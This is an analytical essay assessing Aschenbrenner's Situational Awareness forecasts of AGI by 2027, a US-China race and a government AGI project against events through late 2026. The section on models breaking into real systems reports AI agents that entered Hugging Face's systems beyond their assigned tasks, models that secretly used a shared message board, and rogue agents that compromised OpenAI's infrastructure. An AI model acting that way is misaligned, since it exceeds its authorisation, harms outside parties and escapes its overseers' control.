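# Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness and its forecast of a US–China AGI race

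## What the essays predict, and by when

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published online a book-length series of essays titled *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*. He argues that AI able to do the work of human experts could arrive by 2027, that the American and Chinese governments will come to see it as a matter of national survival, and that the US government will eventually direct the effort to build the AI that follows. He calls that effort The Project.

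Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak; he has said that a memo he sent to the board about weak security was a major reason, which OpenAI denies. He then founded an investment fund, also called Situational Awareness, whose capital Fortune (2026) put at $45 billion before heavy losses in July 2026. This gives him a financial stake in the technical half of his forecast. The fund's largest private investment has been in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and his wife is chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, according to *“AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网).

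People well outside the AI labs read the essays. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that he could imagine a general reading them and concluding that "this requires action". An AI governance expert told the magazine that the essays were a big achievement but that their ideas were "already common wisdom" among insiders.

The argument relies mainly on three terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the cognitive work of human experts, including AI research. In the opening chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner complains that people keep weakening the definition, and he uses the term for a system that could "fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer". Superintelligence is AI much smarter than humans across all domains. An intelligence explosion is the rapid progress that begins once AI systems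 do AI research. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner quotes the mathematician I. J. Good's original argument that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beat every human at intellectual activities could design even better machines. In Aschenbrenner's version, hundreds of millions of copies of an AGI do research in parallel and fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

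### From better models to a world settlement

In Aschenbrenner's forecast, AI improves in leaps large enough for people outside the field to notice. These leaps, along with a frightening demonstration or the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs, convince Washington that AGI is near. The government then takes control of AGI development, perhaps through defence contracts and a "voluntary" merger of the leading labs. The same leaps prompt China to mobilise too, and the two sides race. If the United States and its allies hold a comfortable lead, they use part of it for safety work and the rest to set terms for everyone else.

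In *IV. The Project*, the chapter on government, Aschenbrenner expects the US response to AGI to be as late, clumsy and large as its response to Covid. He recalls that in late February 2020 almost nobody in authority took the virus seriously. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP.

The forecast ends in a settlement that resembles the nuclear order of the 1950s and 1960s. The American-led coalition would offer other countries, including non-democracies, a share in the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise not to use it offensively against them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on dangerous uses. In the China chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner dismisses the alternative, a safety treaty between closely matched rivals, as "fanciful". He argues that each side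 would have too much to gain from breakout, meaning secretly breaking the agreed limit and racing ahead.

Aschenbrenner predicts some of these steps more firmly than others. He flatly predicts the leaps, the wake-up in Washington and The Project. He is less firm about the Chinese effort, writing that "we need to operate under the assumption" that it will come, but allowing that Beijing might prove incompetent or might stifle AI as a threat to the Party. He only hopes for the settlement, which depends on a lead that the democracies may or may not keep. He will have forecast badly if 2028 ends without a government project, but not simply because the world never reaches a settlement.

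He dates most of the chain, usually by pairs of years.

| Date in the essays | What Aschenbrenner expects | Has the date passed by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | "Truly shocking step-changes"; AI brings big tech companies $100 billion or more a year and beats PhDs at raw problem-solving | Nearly; the window closes this month. Largely come true |
| "Around 26/27 or so" | The mood in Washington turns sombre; officials ask whether they need an AGI Manhattan Project | No; the window is about half gone |
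| By the end of 2027 | AGI | No; not yet due |
| "Late 26/27/28" | The Project is under way | No; the window has only just opened |
| 2027/28 | AI agents start to automate software engineering and other cognitive jobs widely | No; not yet due |
| 2028/29 | The intelligence explosion is under way | No; not yet due |
| By 2030 | Superintelligence | No; not yet due |
| Early 2030s | The whole US arsenal is probably obsolete | No; not yet due |

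Aschenbrenner did well on the one forecast period that is almost over. When he wrote, GPQA was one of the hardest tests for AI. Experts scored about 80% on its PhD-level science questions, and the best model scored about 60%. He expected models to master it within a generation or two, and OpenAI's o3 scored about 88% that December. His revenue prediction is harder to grade because he did not make clear whether he meant each company or all of them together. Anthropic's annualised revenue alone reached $81 billion in October 2026, according to a figure 凤凰网 took from Aschenbrenner's own letter to investors, so the industry's total has almost certainly passed $100 billion.

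The Project is supposed to be running before the intelligence explosion begins, so that a government is in charge when it does. Aschenbrenner says that Washington will step in eventually and that only the timing is open. If it stepped in only in the middle of the explosion, he says, it would find far more chaos, and the secrets and the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would already have been stolen.

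### A prediction and a recommendation

Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will take charge of building superintelligence, whether anyone likes it or not. He finds it "an insane proposition" that the government would leave the job to a San Francisco startup. Readers have often taken the essays as a call for a Manhattan Project for AI. He does think the government effort, which he calls The Project, is the least bad option, but he writes that "my main claim is not normative, but descriptive."

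Aschenbrenner reluctantly argues that a government project should build AGI. He writes that he would almost never favour heavy government involvement in technology, and that he is not confident a government project would be competent. He prefers one anyway because he thinks startups cannot keep out a determined foreign intelligence service, competing labs will not slow down together when safety requires it, and no chief executive should personally command a weapon of this kind.

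Either claim could be true without the other. Washington could take over AGI development and handle it badly, or it could leave the labs alone when it should have stepped in. But the prediction depends partly on the case for the recommendation, because Aschenbrenner expects officials to act once they understand the technology and find that case obvious. Anyone who finds the case weak therefore has some reason to doubt the prediction too, although officials have acted on weak cases before.

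Without a date, the descriptive claim is that the government will step in at some point *if* a lab gets close to superintelligence. That is plausible, but almost impossible to refute while superintelligence does not exist. The version dated "late 26/27/28" can turn out to be false, so it is the one worth testing. The result would still depend on what counts as The Project, since Aschenbrenner accepts anything from outright nationalisation to a contracting arrangement like the Pentagon's with Boeing.

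### Why 2027

The other predictions depend on the timing, which Aschenbrenner estimates by simple extrapolation. He counts orders of magnitude, or "OOMs", each a tenfold increase. He estimates that the computing power behind the leading models grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. Better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips, contribute a similar gain. Together, they increase "effective compute" about tenfold a year.

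Between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude, and OpenAI's models went from what Aschenbrenner calls a preschooler's abilities to those of a smart high-schooler. He expects another 3 to 6 orders of magnitude in the four years after GPT-4, with a best guess of about 5, and so another jump in ability of the same size by the end of 2027. Growth at the low end of that range would be noticeably smaller than the growth between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

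The third ingredient is what he calls "unhobbling", which means removing obvious handicaps so that people can use the ability a model already has. Examples include letting a model reason step by step and giving it tools. The base version of GPT-4 scored 5% on a set of agent tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Further training raised that to 20% on release, and by mid-2024 more training, tools and supporting software had raised it to nearly 40%. Aschenbrenner expected the largest gain to come from letting models think for longer. At a human pace of about 100 words of inner monologue a minute, the few hundred tokens (roughly, words) that GPT-4 could use coherently equal a few minutes' thought, while millions of tokens would equal months. A model that could work for that long, use a computer and absorb a company's internal documents would be more like a remote employee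 than a chatbot.

The forecast's weak point is training data. Labs were running short of good text, and Aschenbrenner conceded "a very real chance things stall out" if they found no way around the shortage.

### What Kannegieter doubted, and how it looks now

Two months after the essays appeared, Trent Kannegieter (2024) criticized that weak point and several others in *AI Timelines and National Security*, published on Lawfare, a site on law and national security. He called the high-schooler comparison misleading, because no high-schooler would invent court cases for a legal brief or suggest thickening pizza sauce with glue. He also argued that language models match patterns and cannot reason. The best model then scored 43% on a set of abstract puzzles called ARC, against a human average of 84%, and GPT-4's arithmetic fell below 10% accuracy once the numbers reached five digits. He added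 that good public training data might run out around 2028, and that much of what experts know has never been written down. He counted only one use of the word "hallucination" in the essays' 165 pages, and argued that an AI researcher that fabricated results even occasionally, and then built on them, would soon be useless.

Most of this has held up poorly as a forecast of what models could do by 2026. Kannegieter listed reading papers, designing experiments and analysing results as work that needed a kind of reasoning models lacked, but models now do a good deal of that work inside the leading labs. 晓静 (2026), in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, an article for the Chinese company Tencent's technology news service, reports figures collected by Aschenbrenner showing that OpenAI's research organisation now gets about eight agent workdays for every human workday, up from 0.7 in May 2025. METR estimated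 from Anthropic's internal data that by October 2026 the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance.

That is still not AGI in Aschenbrenner's sense, because people direct the research and the models do not yet replace them. His 2027 deadline has not passed, and his forecast now looks far less fanciful than it did to Kannegieter.

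Kannegieter also thought that, whatever the benchmarks show, it was dangerous to tell national security officials that a contest for survival would be over in a few years, because leaders who believed it could "rationalize almost anything" to win. A sympathetic reviewer, in The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, argued instead that Aschenbrenner might well be wrong, but "better safe than sorry". The two disagree about what being safe means. Preparing early for AGI carries little risk if it means better security at the labs, but a great deal if it means an arms race that would not otherwise have happened.

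### The letter of November 2026

On 24 November 2026, after a quarter in which his fund lost 65%, Aschenbrenner sent his investors a 167-page letter. Dina (2026), *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, takes its headline from the letter's boldest prediction. The essays had predicted only that superintelligence would arrive by 2030.

According to 晓静, Aschenbrenner bases his forecast on the claim that AI has begun to speed up its own development. He estimates that algorithms now improve two to three times as fast as before and that overall progress, including hardware, is 1.5 to 2 times as fast. He expects 2027 to bring about three years' worth of progress at the 2024 pace, with a range of two to six. According to 凤凰网, he predicts that Claude will fully automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November, and that automated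 researchers better than any human will follow at the end of the year.

Aschenbrenner admits in the letter that he assumed the curve behind the Claude milestones rather than fitting it to data. He also concedes that researchers who write fifty times as much code may run only about twice as many experiments, because chips are scarce. He expects such bottlenecks to slow the acceleration but not stop it. The three-year figure is a moderate increase over the speed-up he already sees, but the jump from there to superintelligence in 2028 depends much more on the assumed curve.

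The letter seems to add nothing about governments. The account in 凤凰网 covers chip rents, gold, the S&P 500 and the *Mona Lisa*, but doesn't mention a government AGI project or a race with China. That is weak evidence that he has changed his mind, since investors had other things to ask him about that quarter. But the new dates make it harder to follow the order he thought safest, with The Project running before superhuman AI researchers arrive. If they arrive at the end of 2027, Washington has about a year to get The Project running, and a start in 2028 would be too late, though still within his original window.

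His investments are also slightly at odds with The Project. He expects OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of more than $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and the investor Gavin Baker has pointed out that the fund's main bets depend on the leading labs keeping their pricing power. A forced merger under government direction in 2027 or 2028 could easily take that power away, though a looser arrangement with the labs as well-paid contractors might not. The essays allow for either.

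## How AI shocks were expected to wake governments

Aschenbrenner expects events, more than arguments, to push Washington into starting The Project. In *Situational Awareness*, leaps in AI ability gradually persuade leading scientists and executives, many of them sceptical at first, that AGI is close, and officials then come to agree. The first "genuinely terrifying demonstrations of AI" also occur during this period, and the government, which had done very little, then acts suddenly.

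Aschenbrenner's prediction of a government wake-up is hard to test early. He expects officials to stay indifferent until the government acts, so indifference before his deadline isn't evidence against him. It is more useful to ask whether the shocks he listed have happened and whether officials drew the conclusion he expected from them.

### Covid and the atomic bomb

Aschenbrenner relies on two precedents, one of which is Covid. The mayor of New York was encouraging people to go to Broadway shows only weeks before the shutdown and trillions of dollars in spending.

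The US government took longer to act on the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard saw early that a bomb might be possible, and drafted the letter that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. The government responded by forming an Advisory Committee on Uranium. Enrico Fermi waited months to receive $6,000 (about $135,000 in today's money) for experiments that would show whether a chain reaction could work. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored its report for months. The full effort began only in December 1941. Szilard believed that officials had delayed the project by at least a year.

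The two cases show that the US government can ignore a warning and then act on an enormous scale, which is a fair reply to anyone who thinks it is incapable of something like The Project. But they are a poor guide to timing, because the government took weeks to act on Covid and about 28 months to act on the bomb. If the equivalent shock for AI came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, then at the pace of Covid The Project would have started by the autumn, and it didn't. At the pace of the bomb, it would start around November 2028, just inside Aschenbrenner's window.

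Both governments were also responding to more than a forecast. By December 1941 Europe had been at war for over two years, and by mid-March 2020 people were dying of Covid in American hospitals. The wartime government responded by building the bomb, whereas the first response to Covid was to restrict what people could do. A frightened government could respond to AI in either way, and an official who remembers the lockdowns might favor a moratorium.

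The larger problem is that both cases he chose ended in mobilisation, so they cannot show how often alarms end that way. Climate scientists have warned governments for decades without getting anything like a Manhattan Project. Warnings about the ozone hole led to a successful treaty, and many disease outbreaks have led to little government action. To estimate the odds for AI, one would also have to count the alarms that did not lead to mobilisation.

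### The triggers so far

Aschenbrenner names several developments that could bring the wake-up about. This is how they stood in December 2026:

| Trigger | Verdict |
|---|---|
| AI brings big tech companies $100 billion or more a year | Largely come true |
| AI beats PhDs at raw problem-solving | Come true |
| $10 trillion companies and an "AI mania" | Mania yes; the valuation is unconfirmed |
| AI helps novices make bioweapons | No public demonstration |
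| AI autonomously hacks critical systems | Partly come true: real systems, but not critical ones |
| Discovery that China has infiltrated the labs | Not so far |

The commercial and academic triggers had the least effect on officials. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found that by May 2026 the best model scored 94.3% on GPQA, the science test Aschenbrenner had expected models to master. Google had not reached $100 billion in AI revenue by itself, and Nvidia was worth $5.2 trillion. Aschenbrenner thought that soaring share prices might alert people to AI as the 2020 crash alerted them to Covid. That seems doubtful, because a boom mostly encourages people to buy rather than alarming them as a crash does.

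The public evidence on bioweapons is mixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. Models have improved a great deal since then. In a September 2026 system card, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its risk threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons. That is a company's judgement about risk, and it is unlikely to frighten Congress the way a public demonstration would.

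### Models that broke into real systems

The forecast has been most accurate about hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company limited access to it instead of releasing it to the public. This was a mild warning shot, because the company that built the model also controlled the demonstration.

The incidents that followed were less controlled. In July, OpenAI agents entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without authorisation. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that they were taking part in a cybersecurity test. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2026) said that about a thousand agents took part in the attack and that they knew they were going beyond their assigned tasks. OpenAI discovered only after the attack that models in training had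 been able to use a shared message board for months.

More disclosures came over the next two months. Anthropic reported four cases in which a misconfiguration had connected its models to the internet during tests and the models had entered real outside systems. Meta and Google confirmed similar cases. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had also taken over a German website in May, and that company officials had known for weeks without disclosing it.

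In 2024, Aschenbrenner listed AI hacking critical systems as one possible shock, alongside help with bioweapons "or something else entirely". He deserves some credit for including hacking, since AI agents did break into real systems on their own two years later. However, the website they broke into hosts AI models and is not a critical system like a power grid.

### Evidence of Chinese espionage

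Aschenbrenner thought the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs was "fairly likely to be a major factor in the ultimate trigger". In *Lock Down the Labs*, the security chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he also predicted that the labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the CCP within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026.

Some people think this has already come true. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes the New Yorker's Stephen Witt, who lists Chinese spying among the predictions that have "all" occurred. But Witt credits Aschenbrenner with predicting that spies would *target* AI companies. Predicting that they would get inside, and that the discovery would cause an uproar in Washington, is a much stronger claim.

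The best proof of theft is a case Aschenbrenner cites, in which Linwei Ding, a Chinese engineer at Google, took confidential AI files. A federal jury convicted Ding in January 2026. But the files concerned chips and data-centre software, and the arrest came before the essays, so the case cannot confirm their forecast. Nobody has publicly shown that China has stolen the weights of a leading American model.

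American labs, including OpenAI, have also accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on a rival model's answers. If the accusations are true, the companies probably broke the labs' terms of use. But anyone with enough accounts can distill a model without a spy, and can copy some of its abilities without getting its weights.

There is much better evidence that the labs are easy to steal from. When Aschenbrenner wrote, Google DeepMind rated itself at level 0 on its own security scale, on which a company would need level 4 to have a chance against the most capable states. A year later, *Implications of the AI security gap* still described AI companies as "a long way from state-proof security". Protecting weights from a foreign government would take unprecedented security, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025).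 Kokotajlo also told senators that at least one group of rogue AI agents had seriously compromised OpenAI's internal infrastructure. If a company's own software can do that without anyone intending it, a determined intelligence service probably can too.

However, people who write about the subject often go from saying that the labs' security is weak to saying that the labs have been penetrated, which doesn't follow. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) assumes that China has penetrated the labs and adds that "they are likely penetrated by other powers as well". *Lock Down the Labs* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen saying much the same, but Andreessen calls this "my own assumption". The assumption may well be right. Successful espionage would leave little public evidence, but espionage that nobody discovers can't prompt a government to act.

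The nearest thing to a spy scandal so far involved the chipmaker Nvidia, and it did not concern the theft of an AI model. In November 2026 the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly lost his job after reports of an affair with someone Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, calls an alleged Chinese spy. Huang disputes that the person worked for China.

### How far Washington woke up

The Hugging Face breach slowly got Congress's attention. In early September, Irwin found most politicians busy with other things and the Senate in recess until the 14th, though Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had just announced a bill to ban superintelligence. A week later, senators from both parties were demanding information from OpenAI, and ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) described growing concern in Washington that AI programs could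 elude human control.

On 30 September a Senate subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to testify. The day before the hearing, an advocacy group had sued OpenAI in California to stop its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI called the suit meritless but acknowledged the breach was serious.

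The chairman, the Republican Josh Hawley, wanted to make AI companies liable for damage done by their agents: "if you break it, you pay for it." Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) noted that this put him at odds with the White House and much of his party. Chris Painter, testifying for METR, which had investigated the breach, stressed that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, gave about even odds that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028. He asked the government to make them more transparent and to slow them down, for example by cutting the share of computing power they use for AI research and development from around half to 10%.

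This was a subcommittee on disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. Aschenbrenner predicted sombre conversations in "the halls of the Pentagon", but that prediction is not yet due. Interest has risen quickly, but so far it looks more like the start of a regulatory fight than of a war effort.

Officials also seem to have taken a different lesson from the one Aschenbrenner expected. In his account, a frightening demonstration convinces them that AI is "an utterly decisive military technology" and that the state must build it first. The Hugging Face breach instead showed that a company could lose control of its own models. Officials who draw that lesson have reason to restrain the labs and much less reason to give them trillions of dollars.

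The consensus among executives has changed in a similar way. Kokotajlo says that Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei all now agree on the need to "pace the frontier" but have not yet done so in any meaningful way. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that by December Amodei had published a second essay on the subject, with proposals for legislation. The same week, three US agencies responded to alarming new advances in code-breaking in a sensible and fairly ordinary way, by joining large technology companies in urging everyone to upgrade their encryption quickly.

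### DeepSeek R1, a shock from a rival

In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a model roughly as good at reasoning as OpenAI's o1, released only months earlier. By Dubach's account, DeepSeek had spent an amount the leading American labs would have considered impossibly small. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry, which he told to concentrate on winning.

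R1 was alarming because it came from China, not because anyone thought it was about to escape or attack anything. The natural reaction to a rival's progress is to go faster, so R1 produced race talk and very little caution. But it probably didn't cause Washington's turn toward racing. Trump took office the day R1 was released, and *Reflections on the state of the race to superintelligence* attributes the shift away from regulation and treaties and toward "deregulation and a competitive race with China" to the new administration's ideas.

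Talk of a race didn't lead to the security measures Aschenbrenner wanted. By the end of 2025, the administration was loosening its controls on chip sales to China. Dubach argues that R1 undercuts the case for locking down the labs, because DeepSeek reproduced the method from published papers and reverse engineering. He thinks Aschenbrenner correctly predicted that American advances would spread, but was wrong about how. This may be a little too confident, given the accusations of distillation and how hard it is to rule out theft. But reinforcement learning for reasoning, the kind of method Aschenbrenner most wanted to keep secret, was in public use within eight months of the essays.

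Some have even cited the threat from China as a reason to leave AI companies alone. Senators at the September hearing disagreed about whether slowing AI down would give China the lead. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026) argues that the industry uses fear of China to shield itself from regulation. Aschenbrenner expected that fear to bring the labs under government direction, but in 2025 and 2026 it more often helped them avoid government intervention.

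### Whether the essays help to start the race

Some critics object that Aschenbrenner is helping to cause the government wake-up he predicts. They rely on the theory of securitisation, which studies how an issue comes to be seen as a threat to survival, so that exceptional measures seem justified. On this view, the facts alone don't make something a security matter. Somebody with authority has to declare that survival is at stake, and an audience has to accept it. For example, a country might bomb a launch site across the border after a missile kills five of its people, but nobody expects it to bomb a neighbour's power station whose air pollution kills ten of them a year.

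The political scientist Nathan Sears studied ten threats to humanity in a 2023 doctoral thesis, including nuclear weapons, the ozone hole and climate change. He found that great powers tend to fail at dealing with such threats when they come to see them mainly as threats to the nation. Plans to put atomic energy under international control failed in this way in the 1940s, because the United States and the Soviet Union each feared losing an arms race more than having one. The critics say that Aschenbrenner invites the same failure. By one count, his essays mention "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. The danger that worries him most is that China or another adversary will steal an automated AI researcher. The critics argue that officials who accept this view will race even if nobody is racing against them, and that it will be very hard to persuade them to slow down later.

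If the critics are right, Aschenbrenner's claim to be describing rather than recommending is hard to defend, because The Project becomes more likely as more officials believe it is inevitable. It is unclear how much influence he has had. *America's Superintelligence Project* cites the essays, along with a report to Congress and a post by Ivanka Trump, so the essays have clearly circulated among people who want a government effort. But Washington had plenty of other reasons to see AI as a race with China and would probably have done so without him. The hearing on rogue AI also suggests that the national framing has not shut out the view that the AI itself is the threat.

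Other readers worried that the essays would also wake Beijing. The essays are public, and if China's leaders took them even a little seriously, they might act faster than the Americans. Aschenbrenner's own reasoning supports this worry. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he writes that the "saving grace" of poor security is that the CCP "probably isn't fully AGI-pilled yet", and so is not yet spying as hard as it could. There is no good evidence that the essays changed anyone's mind in Beijing, and the Chinese press has covered him mainly as an investor. The company that made R1 was already working on AI without his encouragement.

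He answers both objections by saying that the technology will force governments to wake up anyway and that, if so, "earlier seems better". He wants a couple of years to secure the labs, prepare officials and build a working merged lab before the intelligence explosion begins. This argument is convincing for security, which takes years to build and threatens nobody, but much less so for the merged lab, which Beijing would almost certainly notice.

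## The government AGI project: forecast, objections and what Washington did

Aschenbrenner leaves the legal form of the merged lab open. In *Situational Awareness* he allows that the government might nationalise the labs and put their researchers on the military payroll, but he expects "a more suave orchestration". The Pentagon might deal with the labs as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, private companies that build weapons to order. Or the labs, the big cloud companies and the government might form a joint venture. He notes that even this would give private companies an unusually large role in a weapon of mass destruction, since American companies make parts for nuclear weapons but are not allowed to possess a finished one.

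He is more specific about what would happen, and outsiders could easily check four of his predictions. The leading labs would merge, more or less "voluntarily", Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, the core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and a coalition of democracies would form to develop superintelligence together. His model for the coalition is the Quebec Agreement, a secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their nuclear efforts. Britain would contribute Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea would contribute their part of the chip supply chain, and the NATO allies would contribute their industry. He doesn't want to copy the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which even the vice president knew nothing about, and suggests that the Senate confirm The Project's senior officials.

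### Why he thinks it has to be the government

Aschenbrenner thinks the threat of espionage is almost enough by itself to make The Project necessary. To keep out Chinese intelligence, a lab would need to vet its researchers strictly, monitor them constantly, have them work in rooms built for classified material and restrict their freedom to leave. It would also need to protect its data centres physically. He doubts that any private company could do this without help from the intelligence agencies.

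A government project might be nearly as hard to secure, though. *America's Superintelligence Project*, which draws on a year of research and favours deeper government involvement, warns that setting up and securing a national project "wouldn't be easy". If China has penetrated all the leading labs, as that report assumes, merging them would bring the spies into the project and let each one steal every lab's algorithmic secrets instead of just one lab's. Strict vetting would catch some spies, but it would also exclude many of the foreign researchers the labs depend on.

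Aschenbrenner also thinks no chief executive should command superintelligence, because they could use it to overthrow the government. He would rather trust the courts, laws and military norms that have restrained American governments for centuries. He writes that the labs' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested", presumably referring to OpenAI's board, which fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

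Many people worry that a government AGI project would replace several powerful companies with one government that nobody could resist. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, the research organisation Forethought found it very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad overall, but tentatively guessed bad because of the concentration of power. Aschenbrenner responds to the worry by arguing that the US military could already seize power if it wanted to, and that nobody tries to prevent this by giving private companies nuclear arsenals.

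That is a good argument against private arsenals, but the constitutional safeguards Aschenbrenner relies on depend on people. A president who attempts a coup today needs thousands of people to obey, and generals can refuse. He notes in a footnote that a lab's chief executive with superintelligence could stage a coup without the lab's employees, because AI would have replaced most of them. A president whose forces were mostly automated would likewise need far fewer people to obey. Congress and the courts might still keep control if somebody designed the AI systems to require their consent, but he admits that hardly anyone has worked on this.

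On safety, Aschenbrenner expects a year in which the situation changes every week and people must make life-or-death decisions with ambiguous data. In his example, tests of whether a model can be trusted give unclear results, and the people in charge must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months. They also learn that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He thinks regulation is too slow for this, and that competing labs would keep racing.

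A government might also keep racing. In Aschenbrenner's example, the argument against delay comes from an intelligence report, which officials would probably take more seriously than a company would. Merging the American labs would improve safety by ending the competition between them, but the rivalry with China would remain. His case rests on the labs being even less competent than the government.

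Finally, he wants The Project to pool Western chips and researchers, win the race against authoritarian states and then prevent dangerous uses of superintelligence elsewhere. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that putting America's computing resources under one organisation would by itself bring the growth of AI training forward by about a year. A well-funded project could go faster still, for a smaller share of GDP than NASA received during the Apollo programme, when its share peaked at under 1%. This suggests that The Project could do a great deal before it needed the trillions of dollars Aschenbrenner envisages. But such a sudden jump could also alarm Beijing and undermine the stability The Project was meant to provide.

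### Two doubts about the prediction

Maxwell Tabarrok (2024), in *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, accepts everything Aschenbrenner says about the power of AI but does not expect The Project. Every tank and missile depends on electricity, he argues, but no government launched a Manhattan Project for electricity, or for steel, explosives or computing. Except in the case of nuclear weapons, armies buy the technologies they depend on from an open industry and keep only the last few steps secret, such as the design of a stealth bomber.

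The central question is whether a powerful model is already a weapon or is more like a raw material that becomes a weapon only when somebody adds secret tools and information. Tabarrok thought it was a raw material and cited Aschenbrenner's own figures, in which GPT-4 solved about 2% of a set of real software problems by itself, but 14–23% inside Devin, an agent that another company had built around it.

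That looked more convincing in 2024 than it does now, because Claude Mythos Preview could exploit software flaws without anyone adding military secrets to it. Still, the government has been able to use such models without owning them. Anthropic engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency (NSA) use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The argument in *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* is also much stronger against nationalising a whole industry than against the Boeing version of The Project, because most of a bomber's supply chain is private too.

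Anton Leicht, in *Three Notes on ‘Situational Awareness’*, objects that the forecast undermines itself. In it, foreign spies and saboteurs target any company that gets close to AGI, and if the company succeeds, the government takes over and leaves it with little profit. Leicht asks, "Then why try to build it at all?" Without private money, he argues, AI would not reach the point at which the government is supposed to step in.

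This fear has not noticeably held back investment so far. In *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, as saying he had been telling other technology leaders for six months that "we're going to be nationalized". At the time, the leading labs were preparing enormous stock market flotations. Investors may not believe Karp, or they may expect the government to pay them well, as it pays Boeing's shareholders.

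Leicht's point about timing has held up better. The wake-up has to come late enough for officials to be convinced but early enough for them to set up The Project before superintelligence arrives. If AGI turns into superintelligence within a year, as Aschenbrenner expects, that window is narrow. Leicht also thought labs that expected a takeover might hide their progress or deliberately stay below the level that would alarm officials. Anthropic instead publicised how dangerous its Mythos model was.

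### From the essays to official language

Silicon Valley had discussed a government AGI project for years, and *America's Superintelligence Project* credits Aschenbrenner's essays with bringing the idea into the mainstream. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress establish a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI, but Congress has not done so. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) agreed that American leadership in AGI was vital but preferred the Apollo programme as a model, because it drew on the whole of society and was less narrowly focused.

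The Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, has also used social media to call for a "new Manhattan Project" to win the AI race. Common Dreams' *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* attacked this as an invitation to secrecy and nationalist rivalry. Then in November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an executive order that compares its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's.

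The Genesis Mission is meant to connect the department's supercomputers and scientific data and use AI to speed up research in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. AI companies take part as partners and keep developing their own models. Nobody has merged the companies or moved their researchers to a secure site as part of the mission. The government compares it to the Manhattan Project and may gain useful experience with large AI systems from it, but it is not an early form of The Project.

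### What the government did in 2026

The government came closest to commandeering a lab on 24 February, after Anthropic refused to loosen contract terms that barred the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on production for national defence, to make the company provide its technology on the Pentagon's terms (Rozenshtein 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*).

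Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, a label it had never before given an American company. Anthropic went to court. A government that was merging the labs into a national AGI effort would be unlikely to start by excluding one of the best.

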